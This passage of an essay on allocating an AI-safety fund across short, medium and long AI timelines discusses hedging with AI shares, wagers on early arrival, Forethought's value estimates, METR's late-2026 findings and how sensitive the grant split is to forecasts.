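A donor may also buy AI shares because they expect the shares to beat the market, rather than as a hedge. In Dickens's 2022 model, these higher returns could matter more than the hedge. With 10% variation in progress and a correlation of 0.2, AI shares needed to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to be a better buy than the global portfolio.

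In May 2026 a reader called OscarD raised the question of investment returns in the comments on Dickens's donation model, which leaves them out. OscarD thought it reasonable to expect returns of 50–100% a year from hedge funds that specialise in AI, based on their past performance. He also suggested that AI and its supply chains might make up about 3% of the world's capital now and nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion, which would multiply an investment by about 30 over roughly a decade.

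Dickens assumes a return of 5% a year after inflation. In the replies, Dickens argued that a fund's results over three to five years don't predict its future returns, because everyone can see them and prices should already reflect them. Stocks that did especially well over such a period have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and successful mutual funds have tended to fall back to average. An investor therefore needs a specific reason to think that the market still undervalues AI. Dickens allowed that there might be one, but was unimpressed by most of the arguments so far.

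The gap between their figures is large. Over seven years, $1 grows to $1.41 at 5% a year, $17 at 50% and $128 at 100%. OscarD's illustration of thirtyfold growth in a decade implies about 40% a year, which is below the range he proposed. Dickens has the stronger argument about past performance, but the claim about AI's future share of capital depends on a view about AI that investors may or may not already share, rather than on past performance.

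The dispute has less effect on how fast a donor should give than those sums suggest. Even for a small donor adding to a large pool, high returns matter only if they beat the other donors' returns, and many of those donors own AI shares too.

### Why wagers on early arrival need payment in advance

A direct wager doesn't require finding shares that follow AI progress, but the winner may not benefit from the payment. Vasco Grilo, a donor who is sceptical of short timelines, has offered an even-money bet of $10,000 on whether superintelligent AI will exist by the end of 2028. A commenter objected that people with short timelines often expect such an AI to kill them, so they would be risking $10,000 for winnings they don't expect to live to spend.

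Grilo replied that a later deadline could make up for this. Suppose the deadline gives the believer a 60% chance of winning, and there is an 80% chance that the winnings are still paid after superintelligence arrives. The expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08, or 8% of the stake. But this assumes that a dollar is worth as much after arrival as before. At these odds, the bet breaks even at a w of 0.83. A believer with a w of 0.2 would need to be 86% sure of winning to break even, and one with a w of zero would not profit at any deadline.

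Grilo's 2024 bet with Greg Colbourn avoids this by paying the believer first. Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation of his choice.

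Colbourn and Grilo both expected to gain from the bet. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, so his expected repayment was about €10,000, and he thought PauseAI could do far more with money in 2024 than at the end of 2027. Grilo calculated that the bet would beat global stocks returning 5% a year if he received at least 60% of what he was owed. He expected to receive 90%, and plans to give the money to animal welfare.

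In effect, Colbourn took out a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. A commenter noticed that any loan due after the expected catastrophe works as the same kind of bet, and an ordinary one would have been cheaper. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, which would have meant repaying roughly €14,000 if the rate held, but he also wanted to show publicly how serious he was.

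Paying in advance moves the risk to the sceptic, who has to trust the believer to pay years later. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 but found it hard to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. He could have locked up other assets as security, but someone who has to lock up $20,000 to receive $10,000 could donate $10,000 of their own money instead and keep the rest.

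## Which timelines offer more leverage, and how well the estimates hold up

A fund that won't get its money back has one chance to divide it well. So far the example has assumed that success matters equally in each scenario. If more is at stake in one scenario, or a dollar does more there, a fund has good reason to lean heavily towards it only if the difference is larger than the likely error in measuring it.

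The most detailed public estimate is Forethought's January 2026 note, in which Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios.

### What each future is worth

The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how well things would go afterwards. Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and they estimate the chance of reaching one if AI does not take over. Humanity would have to meet four conditions, mostly within the next century. They estimate the probability of meeting each condition given that humanity has already met the earlier ones.

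| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
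| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

The first row gives the chance of avoiding a world in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all resources. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead over every other country and the United States an 85% chance. Taylor thinks power would become this concentrated about half the time if China led and 22% of the time if the United States did. The total chance of concentration is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% shown in the table.

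The 2035 future is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 times by MacAskill's. MacAskill is far more pessimistic overall, but only the ratios affect the choice between dates. Both rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. (Taylor's four inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would narrow the gap between 2035 and 2045 but doesn't affect 2027.)

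Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two probabilities. If those were the same for both dates, the ratio would fall to 1.04 for Taylor and 1.06 for MacAskill. Those two probabilities are also the hardest in the table to estimate, and the note calls Taylor's numbers for them "illegible guesses". Taylor and MacAskill add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 future first. They consider the method more important than the results.

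Still, these are the only published figures of their kind, and they can be applied to the example by letting 2027, 2035 and 2045 stand for short, medium and long timelines. The value of the future counts as stakes, so it affects the split. The proportional rule would give short, medium and long timelines $28m, $60m and $12m with Taylor's figures, and $24m, $61m and $15m with MacAskill's, instead of $30m, $50m and $20m. A fund that tops up other people's spending would cut its grants to short timelines from $81m to $61m with Taylor's figures, or $48m with MacAskill's, and give the rest to medium timelines.

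### Different advice for workers and funders

The ratios imply that someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start now plausibly clear the bar. If AI comes soon, there will be too few of them and no time to train more. Money is harder to use on short timelines, because it is hard to find projects that could spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. If AI comes later, funders can build organisations gradually. Progress after AI research is automated would probably also be slower, giving funders longer to hire AI workers that people can still control. The note therefore suggests that people doing direct work focus on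 shorter timelines and that funders look towards 2035.

The advice to funders is about the AI safety community's combined wealth. The fund in the example has $100m, and others will have spent $50m on short timelines. Even if the fund gave everything to short timelines, the total would be $150m, a tiny part of the community's tens of billions. The difficulty of spending money quickly should worry this fund only if other donors are about to spend far more on short timelines than it expects.

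Forethought also reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between two and six times their size over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. In the example, others will have spent four times as much on medium timelines as on short ones, which falls within that range.

### The case for early scenarios

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote the leading reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines. Greenblatt agrees with much of the essay but thinks most people, or at least most of the skilled labour, should focus on short timelines. Greenblatt's reasons are that short timelines are more neglected and are easier to plan for because less will have changed. They are also riskier, which Greenblatt thinks gives most kinds of work more leverage. People may also think more clearly about problems that feel close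 and concrete.

These are mostly reasons for people to choose early work, so the disagreement with Forethought is smaller than it looks. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should aim to improve the future rather than prevent takeover, and that such work may have more leverage if AI comes late. Forethought agrees with the second point, because improvements only matter in futures where humanity keeps control, and those are more likely on long timelines.

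Delaney lists reasons on both sides. Some of the reasons to favor longer timelines apply more to people than to money. For example, many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later. Other reasons apply to both. International agreements may need many steps in sequence, and a later American government may be more willing to regulate AI. Delaney thinks the case for shorter timelines is slightly stronger and suggests that people aim at about the 30th percentile of their own timelines. In the example, that falls exactly on the border between short and medium.

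A fund that tops up others' spending has already accounted for the neglect of short timelines, so it would count that neglect twice if it also raised its estimate of the value of early grants for that reason.

Higher risk in early scenarios can be a separate reason to favor them. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 40% if AI comes early and 20% if it comes later, and a grant removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. The grant then cuts the risk by four percentage points if AI comes early and two if it comes later, a difference that outweighs even MacAskill's ratio of 1.54. Delaney explains why this depends on the overall level of risk. Most of the danger is in early scenarios for somebody who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely, but somebody who thinks it is very likely may see early scenarios as close to hopeless, in which case an extra grant may do more good later, when success is achievable.

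### Work that carries over

Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes sooner.

Suppose each dollar the fund gives to short timelines is also worth 25 cents in the medium scenario and 25 cents in the long one. If x, y and z are its grants to short, medium and long timelines, the proportional fund should now maximise

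0.3 × log(x) + 0.5 × log(y + 0.25x) + 0.2 × log(z + 0.25x).

The best split is $60m for short timelines, $35m for medium and $5m for long. The fund can double its grants to short timelines without leaving the other two scenarios any worse off, because $60m of short-timeline grants is worth $15m in each of them. Medium timelines still get the equivalent of $50m, and long timelines $20m.

| Usefulness of short-timeline grants in the other scenarios | Short | Medium | Long |
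| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $30m | $50m | $20m |
| 10% | $38m | $46m | $16m |
| 25% | $60m | $35m | $5m |
| 50% or more | $100m | $0 | $0 |

The threshold is even lower for a fund that tops up others' spending. It should put all $100m into short-timeline grants if they would be at least about 13% as useful under long timelines.

The result depends on the transfer being one-sided. If grants for every scenario were 25% as useful in the others, the proportional fund would give only $27m to short timelines, $67m to medium and $7m to long. Every grant would then help somewhat in every scenario, so the fund could concentrate on the most likely one.

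Greenblatt gives no figures for either direction, and nobody seems to have measured the effects. How much carries over also depends on the grant, because a trained researcher can change projects more easily than anyone can reuse a plan built around today's leading companies. One reader of Greenblatt's reply thought the transfer could be negative, because the belief that AI is coming soon has helped companies such as Anthropic justify advancing the technology. If grants for short timelines did 10% as much harm in the other scenarios as they did good in the short-timeline ones, the proportional fund should cut them to $25m.

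Delaney points out that people who prepare for an early date can change plans if it passes, whereas people who prepare for a late date may not have time to change. Another reader concluded that short-timeline work should come first and long-timeline work later, if there is still time. That order works for projects that can wait, but a movement that needs ten years to grow has to start at least ten years before it is needed.

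### METR's findings

Forecasts of AI timelines changed sharply in November 2026. The evaluation group METR had just spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

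Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible readings. Public data offer some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, but linked the speedup to reasoning models, which work through problems in steps, rather than to AI doing research.

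### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Five days after METR's report, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much.

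METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with the most aggressive version of their own model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by that date. Simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

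In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then decided that people had read too much into them. AI that is superhuman at AI research might still struggle in fields where data is scarce, and METR's report provides no evidence about this. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up.

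Tadepalli's third objection is that AI doesn't seem to help researchers enough. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. In Greenblatt's model, explaining METR's result requires about a sevenfold speed-up in labour, and Tadepalli calculates that a company with that much help would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies that the latest AI makes labour about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 10–12% faster. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so this comparison leaves out the help it gave, and Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher.

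The record of past forecasts is a reason not to dismiss the early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders mostly overestimated it a little.

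### How far the same people have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their forecasts often enough to show how unstable their estimates are. The first two rows of the table cover AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

| | Earlier forecasts | Latest forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Median 2028 (spring 2025), about 2031 (early 2026) | Group range of 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
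| Lifland | Median 2031 (spring 2025), 2033 (July 2025), 2035 (January 2026) | Group range of 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Ord, transformative AI | Median 2038 (March 2026) | Median 2038 (August 2026) |

Both forecasters' estimates moved several years later and then several years earlier in under two years. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows larger moves over a longer period, with Kokotajlo's median going from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 by the end of 2022.

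A median also leaves out most of the distribution. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029, 35% in the presidential term after that, 13% in the following term and 24% later. Ord told Wiblin in August that transformative AI might arrive within nine months, even though his median was twelve years away.

Even a careful forecaster can make large changes to an estimate. If someone's probabilities are well calibrated, the squared changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is the starting probability. For a forecaster who starts at 28%, that is about 0.20. A jump from 28% to 50% adds only about 0.05 to that total, so several jumps of that size are to be expected. A fund that follows one forecaster should therefore expect large changes in its own plans.

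The fund must also adjust for the assumptions behind the forecasts. If it accepts a 50% chance of short timelines if there is no slowdown, and gives a one in three chance that companies or governments will slow AI enough to rule out short timelines, its overall probability of short timelines is about 33%.

The fund's grants might also change when advanced AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and Mowshowitz has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well in 2027. In the example, once the fund has given $81m to short timelines and $19m to medium, the chance of success is about 28% in the short scenario and 33% in the medium one. A campaign that delayed AI from the short scenario to the medium one in a tenth of short-timeline cases would raise the overall chance of success by about 0.17 percentage points, as much as the fund's last $7m of other grants.

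### What a better forecast would be worth

The fund could pay for research into timelines before it divides its money. Suppose it thinks its two forecasters are equally likely to be right. If it uses an even mix of their probabilities, it adds an average of 2.60 percentage points to the chance of success. If it could first learn which forecaster was right, it would add 2.73. The difference is worth about as much as an extra $6m, so the fund should spend no more than that on the research, even if it were certain to show which forecaster was right.

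If the fund knew which scenario would happen, it could put all its money there and add about 5.1 points, nearly twice as much. No study can provide that certainty, but evidence such as METR's can provide part of it.

### Which disagreements move the money

Some of these disputes matter much more to the fund than others. The table assumes that the fund tops up other people's spending. Its first row is the fund's original plan. Each later row changes one thing, except where stated, and shows the new best split and how much of the possible gain the fund would lose by keeping its original split. When the chance of short timelines changes, the chances of medium and long timelines stay in a ratio of 5 to 2.

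| Assumption | Short / medium | Lost by keeping the original split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures, with a 30% chance of short timelines | $81m / $19m | 0% |
| Taylor's value for each future | $61m / $39m | 2% |
| MacAskill's value for each future | $48m / $52m | 6% |
| MacAskill's values, and twice the takeover risk if AI comes early | $100m / $0 | 2% |
| Short-timeline grants 25% as useful elsewhere | $100m / $0 | 3% |
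| 35% chance of short timelines | $100m / $0 | 1% |
| 65% chance of short timelines | $100m / $0 | 9% |
| 15% chance of short timelines | $19m / $81m | 22% |
| Others spend $150m on short timelines, not $50m | $19m / $81m | 15% |

This fund should put all its money into short timelines whether their probability is 35% or 65%, but its best allocation changes a great deal between 15% and 35%. Ord's forecast implies roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI before 2030, so a fund that trusts Ord should do nearly the opposite of one that trusts Lifland and Kokotajlo. Misjudging how much other donors will spend can do almost as much harm.

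Forethought's ratios change the split by up to $33m but the result by only a few per cent. The ratios would have to be much larger and much more certain to justify moving the whole fund. If value is logarithmic and the higher leverage on short timelines applies to everyone's money, that leverage wouldn't change the split.

Long timelines still get nothing. The fund would support direct work on them only if success there were worth at least 5.7 times as much as in the other scenarios, and neither Taylor nor MacAskill thinks it is worth even as much as in the medium scenario. Using the second forecaster's 50% probability of long timelines would lower the threshold to 1.4 times. A fund that agrees with that forecast and works on improving the future rather than preventing takeover could reasonably meet this threshold if humanity is much more likely to keep control when AI comes late.

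A fund that follows the proportional rule changes its split by as much as the probability changes, so raising the probability of short timelines from 35% to 65% would move $30m. A risk-neutral fund that assumes equal, constant leverage moves all its money at once when that probability passes 42%. The threshold rises to 48% with Taylor's value for each future, and to 52% with MacAskill's. All three thresholds are well inside Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% range, so a small disagreement within one group of forecasters could redirect the fund's whole $100m.
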